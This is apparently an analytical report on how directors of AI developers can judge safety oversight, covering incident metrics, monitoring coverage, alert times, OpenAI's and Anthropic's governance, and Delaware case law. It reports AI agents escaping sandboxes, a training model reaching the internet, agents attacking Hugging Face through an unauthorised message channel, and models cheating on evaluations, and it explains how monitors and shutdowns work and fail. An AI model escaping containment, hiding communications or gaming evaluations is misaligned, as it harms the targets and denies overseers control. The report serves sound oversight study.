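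The disaster was not a fair test of the four tiers, which were only weeks old and did not cover drilling. But it exposed a weakness in any indicator that starts with a leak, because on a drilling rig the first large leak may be the disaster. Earlier warnings have to come from the well. In March, the crew had taken about half an hour to notice fluid flowing into the same well from the surrounding rock. A board that tracked how long crews took to notice such flows would have had reason to ask about the delay. The Baker Panel's independent monitor could not have alerted the board, because the panel recommended it only for BP's American refineries.

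### Incident counts

An AI developer's directors will most likely ask for an incident count first. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) more than 80 times during testing. That number was higher than OpenAI had disclosed or outside researchers had discovered, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

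A director who knew only that OpenAI had counted eighty losses of control could not tell whether its containment was poor or its detection was good. The director would also need to know the number of tests, because eighty losses would be a rate of 8% in 1,000 tests but 0.008% in a million. Other missing information would include how serious the incidents were, when they happened and how many others nobody noticed.

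Better detection can raise the number of reported incidents even as models become safer. Suppose agents escape their sandboxes 100 times in one year and the monitors catch 20% of the escapes, so the board sees 20. The next year, engineers improve both the sandboxes and the monitors. Agents escape only 60 times, but the monitors catch 90%, so the board sees 54. Actual escapes have fallen by 40%, while reported escapes have nearly tripled. If the board responded by cutting the chief executive's bonus, it would give everyone at the company a reason to prefer monitors that catch less.

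To correct for this, a developer needs to estimate what share of escapes its monitors miss. Staff could stage 50 harmless escapes without telling the people who watch the monitors. If the monitors caught 45 of them, the detection rate would be about 90%, and 54 reported escapes would suggest about 60 real ones. That total will be too low if staged escapes are easier to spot than real ones, which is likely because staff can only stage the kinds of escape they have thought of.

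OpenAI's monitoring system offers another way to estimate missed problems. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a news report in Spanish, the first layer scans a model's internal activity for worrying patterns, and OpenAI also sends a second reviewer a random 5% of the activity that this layer does not flag. If the second reviewer found two real problems in a month's sample, the best estimate for all of that month's unflagged activity would be 2 / 0.05, or 40. With only two cases, the true number could plausibly be from about 5 to 145. The estimate also leaves out anything both layers missed.

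Managers who wanted a lower incident count could make the monitors less sensitive, define an incident more narrowly, or combine related events. The July attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents, so a company could count it as one incident or as hundreds. The board should set the definition before the year begins and see any proposal to change it. It should also see who discovered each incident. If a victim or a journalist found it first, the company's own monitoring missed it or was too slow.

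### The share of runs monitored

Coverage is a leading indicator, but it depends on what the company includes in the total, so a high figure can be misleading. Blockchain News reported that OpenAI's monitoring covered more than 99.9% of its internal coding agents' traffic earlier in 2026. But OpenAI's monitors were not running on the cybersecurity evaluations that led to the July incident. The coverage figure was for coding agents, so it need not have included those evaluations.

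OpenAI has since widened its coverage. It now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation that involves a model at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. It also monitors most work with models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. This is an improvement, and a much clearer commitment than a percentage of unspecified traffic. Directors would still want to know which work with these models it doesn't monitor, and who decides whether a new model is as capable as Astra.

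Coverage can also rise without any improvement in safety. Suppose a developer monitors 990 of its 1,000 runs, or 99%, and the other ten are its most dangerous tests. If staff then add 1,000 short, harmless, monitored runs, coverage rises to 99.5%, but the ten dangerous tests remain unmonitored. A list of every unmonitored run, with a reason for each, would be much harder to improve this way.

Directors learn nothing from the share of runs with an approved safety case if the developer requires one for every run and enforces the rule, because the share will always be 100%. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI now requires a link to an approved safety case for every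 research job in which a model acts as an agent. Staff could also meet this rule by attaching the same vague document to hundreds of jobs. Directors would learn more from the number of safety cases that reviewers sent back and the number of incidents that a safety case had ruled out.

### The time from breach to alert

In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. Business Today's *How OpenAI is monitoring its advanced AI models* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person began to review it three minutes later. But an automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). A board needs to know both the time from breach to alert and the time from breach to stop,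 which in this case was about 2 hours 45 minutes.

Raj reports that OpenAI has since introduced Control Room, a system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. People still have to make some of those decisions. According to SecurityWeek, responders must pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. OpenAI also aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes, so a model could carry on for about an hour if both steps took the full 30 minutes.

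OpenAI measures its 30-minute target for alerts from when the worrying activity reaches the monitoring system, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), so a run without monitors cannot miss the target. In July, according to California's complaint, OpenAI said it did not learn that it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. An average based only on alerts from OpenAI's own monitors would omit that delay.

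The omission can greatly change the result. Suppose a developer has ten breaches in a year. Its monitors catch eight after 15 minutes each, and outsiders report the other two after five days. The average detection time is 15 minutes for the eight, but about 24 hours for all ten. Even that is too low if some breaches were never found.

OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from July with its new monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This suggests that the new monitors would have given staff time to step in. But OpenAI ran the test itself, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation. OpenAI had also expanded the monitoring in response to this incident, so the replay is weak evidence of how the monitors would handle an unfamiliar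 one.

Management could shorten the time to alert by making the monitors far more sensitive, but responders who get 200 false alarms a day will probably start to dismiss real ones. The board should therefore see the number of false alarms too. Directors could also arrange an unannounced drill, in which an outsider stages a harmless breach and records how long staff take to stop it. The drill would test the whole response, including the shutdown that failed in September, provided nobody warned the staff.

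### Overdue commitments and exceptions

A list of overdue commitments is easy to produce, and directors can read it without technical knowledge. But staff can shorten the list by extending deadlines or marking unfinished work as finished. The Baker Panel found that staff at BP's refineries sometimes closed items from safety audits without correcting the underlying problem, and that several types of problem kept recurring in later audits at four of the five refineries. A board should therefore ask how many deadlines management has moved and how many closed items have returned.

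A list of promises sorted by due date will leave out those tied to an event. For example, OpenAI undertook to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached the Critical level. Such a promise becomes overdue only when the event happens. The board can ask for a forecast of when that might be and set a deadline well before it.

An exception is permission to depart from a safety rule, for example to run a test with a monitor switched off. The number of exceptions falls if staff follow the rules more closely, but it also falls if they stop asking for permission, if management replaces ten narrow exceptions with a single broad one, or if someone rewrites the rule so that nobody needs one. Zero exceptions in a busy year would be reason to check whether anyone is applying the rule. A high number may only mean that the rule is badly written and that staff are honest about when they need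 to depart from it.

Directors can learn more from when and why managers grant exceptions to a safety rule than from how many they grant. Twelve exceptions spread evenly over a year may be routine, but twelve in the two weeks before a launch suggest that managers are setting the rule aside to meet the deadline. The board could require managers to record who approved each exception, what extra protection applies while it lasts and when it expires. Directors could then choose a few of these records themselves at each meeting and read them in full.

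## Judging a board by its independence, powers and resources

A director who wants to examine safety exceptions needs the right to see the records, the knowledge to understand them and no reason to ignore problems. Outsiders can check some of this in the charters, stock-exchange filings and agreements with regulators that describe a company's board. Structural proxies are features of a board's set-up that people use in place of direct evidence about its work. The main ones are independence, authority, expertise, and staff and access.

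### What each proxy can show

Independence means that directors have no job, business interest or personal tie that would give them a reason to please management. An independent director can vote to delay a release without risking her salary. But independence does not ensure that she works hard, and standard definitions of it miss some ties. In *It Pays to Have Friends* (2009), Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim also counted social connections to the chief executive, such as having attended the same university. They found that 87% of the large American boards they studied were independent by the conventional definition, but only 62% were independent when social ties were included. The boards that met both definitions paid their chief executives less.

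Authority is the legal power to make management do something, such as hold back a model. Directors without this power can only advise. An unused power is hard to interpret, because management may be behaving well in the expectation that directors would use it, or the directors may be too afraid to use it.

Expertise makes directors harder to mislead, since someone who has designed capability tests will notice a weak one. But experts can also be as willing as management to take risks. Bernadette Minton, Jérôme Taillard and Rohan Williamson found in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (2014) that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the 2008 crisis and did worse during it. The experts may have understood the risks and judged them worth taking for shareholders.

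Staff are people who work for the board, and access is the right to see records and question employees. Not For Private Gain notes that before and during the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel they were not supposed to have. A director who spent ten seconds on each would need 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks, to review them. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli found that American banks with stronger and more independent risk-management departments before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it. This may be because cautious banks hire more risk managers, and the departments served the whole bank, not only its board, but the study is still some of the better evidence that resources matter.

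### Do companies with independent boards do better?

Researchers have studied independence more than any other proxy, and the results give little reason to rely on it. In a well-known test, *The Non-Correlation Between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (2002), Sanjai Bhagat and Bernard Black scored the boards of large American companies by subtracting the share of insiders from the share of independent directors. A board of ten with seven independent directors, two executives and one retired executive would score 0.7 − 0.2, or 0.5. Companies that were doing badly tended to make their boards more independent, but Bhagat and Black found no evidence that this helped. They also found some hints that companies with more independent boards did worse.

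A comparison like this can hide a real benefit. If companies add independent directors when they are struggling, those directors will tend to appear alongside poor results they did not cause. Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach's review *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution* (2003) discusses this problem. Its title refers to companies choosing boards to suit their circumstances. The review concluded that the share of outsiders on a board does not predict the company's performance but does predict some of the board's decisions, including whether it replaces the chief executive after bad results. The finding about decisions is narrower, but what a board does is closer to oversight than profit is.

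Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas avoided the problem in *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (2010) by studying companies that new American rules forced to add outside directors after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. On average, the change had little effect on performance. Performance improved at companies that outsiders could easily learn about and worsened at companies where information was hard to obtain.

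An AI developer's safeguards are very hard for an outsider to learn about. If the finding also holds for safety oversight, independent directors without staff or access might do worse than directors who know the business. It may not hold, since all of these studies measured financial results, and a board could prevent a disaster without changing those results. But the finding is still a good reason to score independence and access together.

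When directors joined the board may also matter. In *Co-opted Boards* (2014), Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen found that monitoring was weaker when a larger share of directors had joined after the chief executive took office, even if those directors met the usual definition of independence.

### The powers of OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has strong powers on paper. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, demanded these powers before allowing the restructuring of October 2025. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires OpenAI to sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over the commercial company's actions on safety and security. The committee can also halt a release even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit it. The Delaware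 Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same power.

The terms do not make clear whether the committee must approve each release or only has a chance to object. If the committee does not respond, the release is blocked under the first arrangement but goes ahead under the second. An approval right normally means that nothing happens until the committee agrees, but the memorandum describes this one as "consistent with current practice". OpenAI has published neither the September 2024 board resolution that set out the committee's authority nor the contract.

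The other uncertainty is whether the committee can stop work on a model that OpenAI does not plan to release. The memorandum lets it require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". Halting a release would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were taking part in an internal evaluation. The SSC also oversees model development, and one could reasonably read its power to require safeguards as covering a dangerous test. But the memorandum's wording could also mean that halting a release is the most it can order.

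The memorandum's mission-only rule excludes stockholders' financial interests from safety and security decisions, but the OpenAI Foundation is itself a large stockholder. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation also holds a warrant that will give it more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) raises the concern that this could bias the SSC towards speed. The directors would not receive the money themselves, but one might sincerely believe that a richer Foundation could cure more diseases, and so count the money as part of the mission.

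OpenAI would find it hard to weaken the committee quietly. It has to give California's attorney general the contract, any material amendments to it, and advance notice of material changes to the SSC's authority. The notice doesn't give him a veto over those changes, but he can take OpenAI to court if it breaks the memorandum.

### Two boards with nearly the same members

The Foundation's power to appoint and remove the commercial company's directors would be a strong check if different people sat on the two boards. Of the eight Foundation directors on OpenAI's June 2026 list, only Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, did not also sit on the commercial board. In July, the Foundation added David Vélez, head of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, head of the financial company BNY, to both boards. Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC on 9 September and, according to the Foundation,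 is a non-voting observer on the commercial board.

If nobody has left, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the commercial board they are supposed to control. Kolter and Christiano would need four of those nine to vote with them to remove a director. The SSC had four members in November 2025, three of whom were also commercial directors. If all four have stayed, Christiano's arrival means commercial directors hold three of its five seats, a smaller majority than on the Foundation's board.

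OpenAI wrote that the overlap would "avoid fragmented governance". This is partly right, because directors who attend both boards will know more about the business than directors who attend only the Foundation's. But OpenAI can already give people that knowledge without giving them a second set of duties. Kolter may attend all meetings of the commercial board and its committees, and he receives the information its directors regularly get, but he does not vote.

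The attorneys general required that, within a year of the restructuring, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board, but they described the condition differently. Delaware's summary calls for at least two such directors, including the SSC's chair, and Christiano's appointment appears to satisfy this. California's memorandum says that "at least one current NFP [non-profit] director" besides the chair will serve only on the non-profit's board. If "current" means on the board at the date of the memorandum, Christiano does not count, because he joined more than ten months later, and one of the earlier directors would have had to leave the commercial board by late October 2026. If it means on the board at the deadline, he counts.

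OpenAI said a second director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board, which fits the stricter reading. But a newcomer who has never been a director of the commercial company would probably serve the condition's purpose better. If OpenAI appointed one, it could fail a check of the formal condition even though the newcomer was probably the better choice.

Most of the commercial board's members must be independent, but the board decides who qualifies. The definition excludes employees and anyone with a relationship that could compromise their judgment. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, but Not For Private Gain objects that a majority of the directors have other ties to OpenAI's business. Vélez and Vince, for example, run companies that OpenAI profiles as customers on its website. A customer has good reason to want OpenAI's models to be reliable, but it may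 also want the next one soon.

OpenAI does less well on the test from *Co-opted Boards*. Only Altman and Adam D'Angelo remain from the board that existed before Altman's dismissal in 2023, and the other nine directors joined after he returned. This measure is crude, because the chief executive does not formally choose the directors and because it does not distinguish Christiano from the others who joined after Altman's return. Christiano wrote when he joined that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, which makes him an unlikely choice for anyone who wanted an undemanding director. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, so he is also well able to judge its safety work. He is also an adviser at the US government's AI testing centre, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and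 from all model evaluations.

Shareholders might also remove directors whom they consider too cautious. Not For Private Gain explains that a two-thirds vote is enough, though shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board this way in any twelve months. At the restructuring, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. If the Foundation opposed a removal and every share carried one vote, the other shareholders would need about 90% of their votes (66.7 out of 74). Even if they succeeded, the Foundation would appoint the replacement. This threat seems much weaker than that of directors with divided loyalties.

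To address divided loyalties, the memorandum requires yearly training for directors who serve on both boards. The training may help them recognize when they are acting for the Foundation and when for the commercial company. But outside lawyers provide it together with the chief compliance officer of the company the directors are meant to oversee.

### Who does the committee's work

The memorandum's terms on resources are generous. The commercial company must give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, technology and research access it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is needed, the Foundation's board decides. A committee with these rights could get ten engineers, as long as the directors who also sit on the commercial board supported the request.

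Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September 2026 that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation had hired people to make grants and run its operations, but it had no chief executive. The coalition wrote this before Christiano's appointment, which added an expert to the SSC but not an employee. The committee might be using staff OpenAI has not mentioned, or borrowing the company's engineers. These engineers would know the systems well, but they would then return to managers whose work they had just criticised.

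Testimony by Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, makes it less likely that the Foundation has a hidden oversight team. In the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI, a lawyer asked him whether the non-profit had staff working on AI safety research. Taylor indicated that it did not, calling it a "grantmaking organization" and saying that the commercial company "ensures safety". His answer suggests that he regards safety mainly as the company's job, but the question was about research, so it does not settle what help the SSC gets.

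Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer in the coalition, told 80,000 Hours in *The nonprofit refuses to die* (2025) that leaving the job to "four volunteer corporate directors" would be "a big failure mode", though he was fairly positive about the directors themselves. The committee has since used its authority to delay releases, according to Kolter's testimony, so it can act without a visible staff. But a small committee will struggle to find problems that nobody has brought to it.

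### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gives an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, power over who sits on its board but not over individual releases. The Trust is meant to have five trustees with expertise in areas such as AI safety, national security and public policy. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who comes from global health, chairs it, and Anthropic has announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court. The Trust holds a single Class T share that pays nothing and that the trustees cannot sell, so they have less reason to want fast growth than OpenAI's Foundation does.

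The Trust gained its power to elect directors gradually, as Anthropic passed milestones for time and funding. Anthropic announced that Trust-appointed directors had become a majority when Vas Narasimhan joined the board, which Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, dates to 14 April 2026. The prospectus that Anthropic filed for its stock-market listing in October keeps the principle that the Trust elects a majority, but the arrangements for the deciding seat are complicated. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* gives the division:

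| Seats | Who fills them |
|---|---|
| 3 | The Trust |
| 3 | Other shareholders, with the founders holding a majority of the votes |
| 1 | The Trust nominates, but the board's nominating committee must consent to the appointment or removal |

Head Topics expects the founders to control that committee. Reuters reports that Anthropic is using an exemption from stock-exchange rules to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on it. Control of the committee would give the founders some power over the Trust's majority. They could not choose the seventh director through the committee, but they could reject candidates. If they kept doing so, the seat would stay empty and the board could split three against three. If the seventh director began to side with management, the Trust could not remove them without the committee's consent.

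The listing also gave the founders more power in shareholder votes. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, the seven co-founders direct one Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each continuing founder has one vote on how to use it. Four founders who agree can therefore fill the three board seats that do not belong to the Trust. Anthropic justifies this by the founders' commitment to its mission, and public investors may well care less about safety than the founders do. But all seven have worked at the company since it began, so they are not independent of management.

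Anthropic's original design, published in 2023, let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the new filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He expects the Trust to run the company once enough founders have left. At that stage the board will divide into three groups elected in different years, so hostile shareholders would usually need more than one annual election to replace most of it. The filing also provides for the Trust's special share to disappear. Directors would still have to follow the company's public-benefit provisions, but the trustees could no longer replace directors who did not.

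Suppose Anthropic's executives want to release a model on Friday and the trustees believe it is dangerous. The trustees can advise the board to stop the release, or replace some directors and hope that the new ones act in time. They cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. OpenAI's committee could block such a release directly. The Trust is much better suited to slow disagreements about the company's direction than to an urgent disagreement about one model.

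The board's two-member safety and risk committee will probably handle urgent disagreements. Narasimhan, who sits on it, has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, so he knows how a company takes a risky product through staged tests and outside review. His expertise in detecting whether a model is hiding its abilities is less obvious. Mowshowitz similarly describes the Trust as looking like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

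### Committees at companies with a controlling founder

Six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the voluntary White House Accord on 29 September 2026, promising, among other things, an independent board committee. Knowing who sits on a committee is only part of judging its independence, because members must also be able to oppose management without losing their seats.

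| Company | Who controls the election of directors | What a member who blocked a release would risk |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who have long held a majority of the votes in its parent, Alphabet | The founders could vote the member off the board |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, who holds a majority of the votes | Zuckerberg could do the same |
| xAI | Elon Musk, who controls its parent, SpaceX | Musk could do the same |
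| Nvidia | Ordinary shareholders; its founder holds only a few per cent | Shareholders angry about lost sales could vote the member off |

A founder with a majority of the votes can also protect a cautious director from impatient investors, as Anthropic's founders say they will. The founder could use the same votes against that director, so the usefulness of this proxy depends heavily on what the founder wants.

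To settle a privacy case brought by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Meta, then called Facebook, had to create a privacy committee designed to limit its founder's power. *FTC Imposes $5 Billion Penalty and Sweeping New Privacy Restrictions on Facebook* (2019) describes the terms. An independent nominating committee would choose the members, all independent directors, and only a supermajority of the board could remove them. An outside assessor would report to the privacy committee every quarter.

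A safety committee on this model would score well for independence and access. But the privacy committee's formal structure was not enough to satisfy the FTC, which had designed it. In 2023, the FTC alleged that the company had not fully complied with the settlement. The company disputed this. Even if the FTC was right, privacy might have been worse without the committee.

### A board that meets every formal condition

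A safety committee could pass a check of its formal independence, authority, expertise and access and still miss most problems. A hypothetical committee might have five independent members, including two experts in machine learning, with the power to halt any release and a right to every document in the company. But it meets for only three hours each quarter, and management takes 30 high-risk decisions a quarter, so the directors would have six minutes for each if they discussed them all. They also receive 600 pages of papers the night before each meeting.

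A checklist goes wrong here because it adds up strengths that in practice depend on one another. To stop a dangerous release, directors have to learn of the problem, understand it, be willing to act and have the power to act. Suppose the imaginary committee has a 10% chance of learning of a given problem and a 90% chance of passing each later step. If the steps are independent, its chance of stopping the release is:

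0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 7%

A second committee has a 60% chance of succeeding at each of the four steps, so it stops about 13% of dangerous releases (0.6⁴). The first committee has a higher average score, 0.7 against 0.6, but is only about half as likely to stop a dangerous release. Appointing another expert would barely help the first committee, but raising its chance of hearing about problems from 10% to 50% would let it stop about 36% of dangerous releases.

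Research on ordinary boards supports the concern about time. Eliezer Fich and Anil Shivdasani, in *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?* (2006), found that companies where most outside directors held three or more board seats were less profitable. Their chief executives' jobs also depended less on performance. Narasimhan, Vélez and Vince each run a large company, which probably takes more time than a third board seat does. *Are Boards Designed to Fail?* (2016), a review by Steven Boivie and colleagues, argues that directors of large, complex companies face so many barriers to getting and processing information that they may be unable to monitor continuously.

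Full-time staff could partly relieve the problem. If two analysts examined all 30 decisions and chose the three most worrying, the imaginary committee would have an hour for each. The analysts would largely decide what the directors saw, so it would matter who hired them and whether management could influence their careers. An outsider assessing the committee should ask how many people work only for it, how early its papers arrive, and whether an engineer can contact it without a manager's permission.

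At OpenAI, the gap could lie in Kolter's right to information. He receives what management regularly shares with the commercial board, plus anything else it shares with that board on safety and security. If management kept a failed test from the commercial directors, he would not be told of it under this right either. He would have to learn of it another way, such as from an engineer, or already suspect enough to ask.

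## Judging a board by what it knew and what it did

Kolter's right to information does not show what he and his fellow directors learned or what they did about it. Delaware courts have asked those questions about company directors since the 1990s, usually after a disaster has cost stockholders money. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so the courts' test would apply to their directors. Judges developed it to decide when directors should pay damages, not to grade boards, but the cases show which records can help an outsider assess oversight.

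### Reporting systems and red flags

In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors did not have to set up a system to find wrongdoing they had no cause to suspect. Chancellor William Allen, a Delaware judge, took a stricter view in *In re Caremark* (1996), writing that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for bringing wrongdoing to their attention. Caremark, a healthcare company, had pleaded guilty to mail fraud in a case about payments to doctors who referred patients to it, and had paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements. Allen still thought the stockholders' case against the directors was weak, and he approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing.

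The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Under that ruling, stockholders can win by showing either of two things:

- The directors utterly failed to set up any system of reporting or controls.
- The directors had such a system but consciously failed to monitor it, for example by ignoring red flags, which are clear warnings that something is wrong.

Either way, directors are liable only if they knew they were not doing their job. In *Stone*, the bank AmSouth had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its staff failed to report suspicious transactions. Its directors had set up compliance departments and received regular reports from them. The system had failed, but the court dismissed the case because the directors had made a real attempt to oversee compliance.

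The knowledge requirement matters because Delaware lets companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith. Suppose an AI developer's directors receive a monthly list of each time a model escaped its sandbox. If they read the list and miss an obvious pattern, they have probably been careless and will pay nothing. If they decide to stop reading it because the news is always bad, they could be liable.

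### What the Blue Bell and Boeing records lacked

Stockholders almost never won these cases until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died in the outbreak. The company recalled everything it made and laid off more than a third of its workforce. A lower court dismissed the stockholders' suit, but the Delaware Supreme Court revived it. Blue Bell made only ice cream, so food safety was "mission critical", and the directors had to make a good-faith effort to oversee it themselves.

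*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) concerned two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. A lower-court judge, Morgan Zurn, let the stockholders' case against the directors go ahead. In both cases, the stockholders had obtained board records before they sued, and much of their argument relied on what was missing from those records.

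| Kind of record | Blue Bell | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| Committees | No committee dealt with food safety | No committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the audit committee concentrated on financial risk |
| Agendas | No schedule for discussing food safety regularly | No regular time for aircraft safety |
| Management's reports | No rule required management to report on food safety. Directors heard good news but not about alarming test results | Management reported on safety only when it chose to, and employees' safety complaints had no set route to the board |
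| Minutes | No sign of regular discussion of food safety | After the first crash, directors accepted management's assurances that the aircraft was safe and put off an internal investigation |

Blue Bell argued that it had safety manuals and that government inspectors visited its plants. The court accepted this but replied that the manuals and inspections operated below board level. An AI developer could likewise have excellent engineers, a detailed safety framework and outside testers while its directors learned nothing from them.

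The first Boeing crash was also a red flag. Zurn found it reasonable to infer that the directors had treated it mainly as a publicity and legal problem and had not asked whether the aircraft was safe. This part of the ruling did not depend on whether Boeing had a safety committee, because directors have to respond to a disaster however they learn of it.

Directors can also fail with the evidence in front of them. The drug company in *In re Clovis Oncology* (2019) was running a cancer drug trial whose rules counted a patient as responding only if a second scan confirmed that the tumour had shrunk. Management also reported unconfirmed responses, which made the drug look more effective. A Delaware judge held that the directors, several of whom were experts, could plausibly have seen this from their board papers and done nothing. A director who receives a capability score without knowing how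 staff treated cheating by the model is in a similar position, except that a director who doesn't know the scoring rule hasn't consciously ignored anything.

None of these rulings found that directors had behaved badly. The judges were deciding whether the cases could go ahead, so they assumed the stockholders' allegations were true. Blue Bell's case later settled for $60 million and Boeing's for $237.5 million, both before trial.

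### Why the test catches only gross failure

Allen called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win. He thought this was sensible because capable people would refuse to become directors if they had to pay for honest mistakes. A board escapes liability when the stockholders cannot show bad faith. The directors may still have been grossly negligent, so the result does not show that they oversaw the company well.

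The courts have also mostly applied the test to broken laws. In *In re Citigroup* (2009), stockholders sued the bank's directors for ignoring signs of trouble in the mortgage market. The judge dismissed the claim because taking business risks is part of a bank's work. A developer that skips a safety test it promised voluntarily has not necessarily broken any law, so a claim against its directors might also be dismissed. Their defence is weaker where a law such as California's SB 53 penalises the company for departing from its own published framework.

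Courts apply the test only after something goes wrong, because until then stockholders have no loss to sue over. An idle board that avoids a bad outcome by luck never has to produce its minutes in court.

Boards have also learned what judges look for. Since 2019, corporate lawyers have advised them to assign important risks to a committee, put those risks on the agenda and record the discussion. This is good advice, but an idle board can follow it too, so missing records are much more informative than good ones. Suppose that 95% of diligent boards and 80% of idle ones now have a safety committee that keeps proper minutes, and that an observer initially considers the two kinds of board equally likely. Finding such a committee raises the probability that the board is diligent only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or 54%, while finding none lowers it to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20), or 20%.

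### Who can sue and who can see the records

Stockholders bring these cases on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company and not to people it has harmed. They must normally show first that at least half of the directors could not decide impartially whether the company should sue. Delaware has a separate claim for stockholders who think a public benefit corporation's directors failed to balance its interests properly. To bring it, they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

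At OpenAI, stockholders could sue the directors of the commercial company. But the SSC belongs to the Foundation, which has no stockholders. The Foundation could sue as a stockholder of the commercial company, but nearly all its directors would be deciding whether to sue themselves. In practice, the attorneys general of Delaware and California are most able to hold the Foundation's directors to their duties.

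Stockholders with good reason to suspect wrongdoing can inspect some of a Delaware company's records before suing, as they did at Blue Bell and Boeing. In March 2025, Delaware narrowed this right mainly to formal documents, such as minutes and the papers that directors received. Emails between directors are now harder to get unless the company has failed to keep proper minutes. The available records may therefore make a board look more or less attentive than it was, depending on how its secretary wrote the minutes.

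Public officials can ask for more. On 4 August 2026, a group of state attorneys general (2026) asked OpenAI to preserve all materials "relating in any way" to the attack on Hugging Face, which would cover any committee minutes on the subject. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley was investigating OpenAI over the attack. The subcommittee gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and hand over records, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. A single legislator's request is easier to resist. Representative Greg Casar complained that OpenAI had answered his letter by pointing to its published reports and had not released the logs he wanted.

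### What OpenAI's directors said they were not told in 2023

Former OpenAI directors have described how hard it was to get information before they dismissed Altman in November 2023. Helen Toner, one of the four who voted to remove him, gave the fullest account on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release in 2022 from Twitter, and that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund. She also said he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the board could not know how well those processes were working.

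Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025) describes a case in which a director checked a claim by management. In late 2022, Altman told the board that a joint safety board of OpenAI and Microsoft had approved three new features of GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and found that the joint board had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. According to Hagey, OpenAI's independent directors learned of this only because an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting.

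These accounts come mainly from one side of a bitter dispute, and some of the incidents have innocent explanations. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview, built on a type of model that customers could already use, so its executives may not have thought the release important enough to tell the board about. OpenAI said Altman's ownership of the fund was temporary and that he did not profit from it. The claim about the three approvals is more serious because it concerns a statement that a document contradicted.

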